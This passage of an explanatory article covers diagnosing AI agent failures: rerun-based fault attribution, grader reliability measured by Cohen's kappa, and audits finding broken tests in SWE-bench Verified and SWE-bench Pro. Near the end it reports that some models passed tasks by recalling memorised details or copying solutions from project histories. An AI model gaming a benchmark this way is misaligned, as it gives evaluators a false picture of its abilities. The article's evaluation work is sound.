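Newer methods go beyond a single reading of the log. *When Agentic Executions Fail* describes a system called AgenTracer that corrects or corrupts steps and replays the run. Spectrum analysis adapts a statistical method from ordinary debugging, which identifies parts of a program that run more often in failures than in successes. If the shop's agent used the forecasting tool in nine of ten failed runs and two of ten successful ones, the developer would suspect the tool. But the agent may use it only for difficult orders, so the developer would still need a rerun to show that the tool was the cause. A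 language-model judge is also most useful as a quick way to choose which steps to test.

### When the grader is wrong

Reruns depend on a grader to decide which ones succeeded. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* compared automatic graders with a person's verdicts on 100 answers. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

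A majority vote of three language models agreed with the person on 75 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.75. The vote accepted 25 answers and the person accepted 38. Two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree 56% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.56 and kappa is 0.43. A grader that looked for words from the reference answer had a kappa of only 0.05, almost no better than chance.

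A poor grader can hide much of a real effect. The three-model vote accepted half of the answers that the person considered correct and about 10% of those the person considered wrong. At these rates, the success rates of 20% and 80% in the invented kettle example would appear as about 18% and 42%, shrinking the effect from 60 points to 24. A person could avoid this by grading the reruns, or at least a sample large enough to correct the automatic scores.

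The same paper shows why attributing errors requires runs without the fault. The researchers changed one value in a tool call, for example from London to Manchester in a weather request. When the change visibly affected the call, 78% of the final answers were wrong according to the vote. Correcting for the vote's strictness gives the 62% estimate mentioned earlier, with a range of 46% to 73% across models.

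Neither figure measures the effect of the fault, because these agents also failed often without it. According to the vote, GPT-4o-mini answered 24.4% of questions correctly without a changed value and 16.2% with one, a drop of only 8.2 points. The drop for o3-mini was 11.7 points, but DeepSeek-V3 did 15.9 points better with the change. That last result probably reflects a difference in the tasks, because the figures with a changed value include only tasks where the change took effect. A fair comparison would run each of those tasks with and without the change.

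How far a bad value spreads also depends on whether the model rejects it before the call runs or recovers from it afterward. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 95% of the changed values before the call ran. GPT-4.1-nano rejected 37.5%, and reached the right answer only 2.9% of the time once a changed value had visibly affected the call. Across nine models, how well a model rejected bad values had no clear relation to how well it recovered from them, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relation.

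### When the test is wrong

Sometimes the agent and its tools both work, but the test wrongly marks the task as failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* lists measurement problems among six recurring groups of failures in agent research. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model has to fix an issue in an open-source program without seeing the tests that grade its code.

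OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentioned, so a working solution with another name failed.
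- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original code change had fixed three issues, and the description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to at least about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, since the other 362 weren't audited. If these problems were truly impossible, no model could score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests would account for much of the gap between that and a perfect score.

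Flawed tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Models can learn such details in training because the benchmark's problems and solutions are public.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the full set). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, but the true share could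 be higher because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter passed. A separate audit of the whole set, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Some broken tasks can make a model look better because their tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'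 histories.

A developer can check a test much like a tool result, by keeping the agent's code fixed, correcting the test and grading the code again. Running the original solution won't show whether the test is too strict, because the project's programmers wrote both together. It is better to run several correct solutions by different people, since a fair test should pass them all. To find out whether a test checks too little, the developer can submit a solution with a deliberate gap, such as reorder code that handles kettles but ignores toasters, and see whether it passes.
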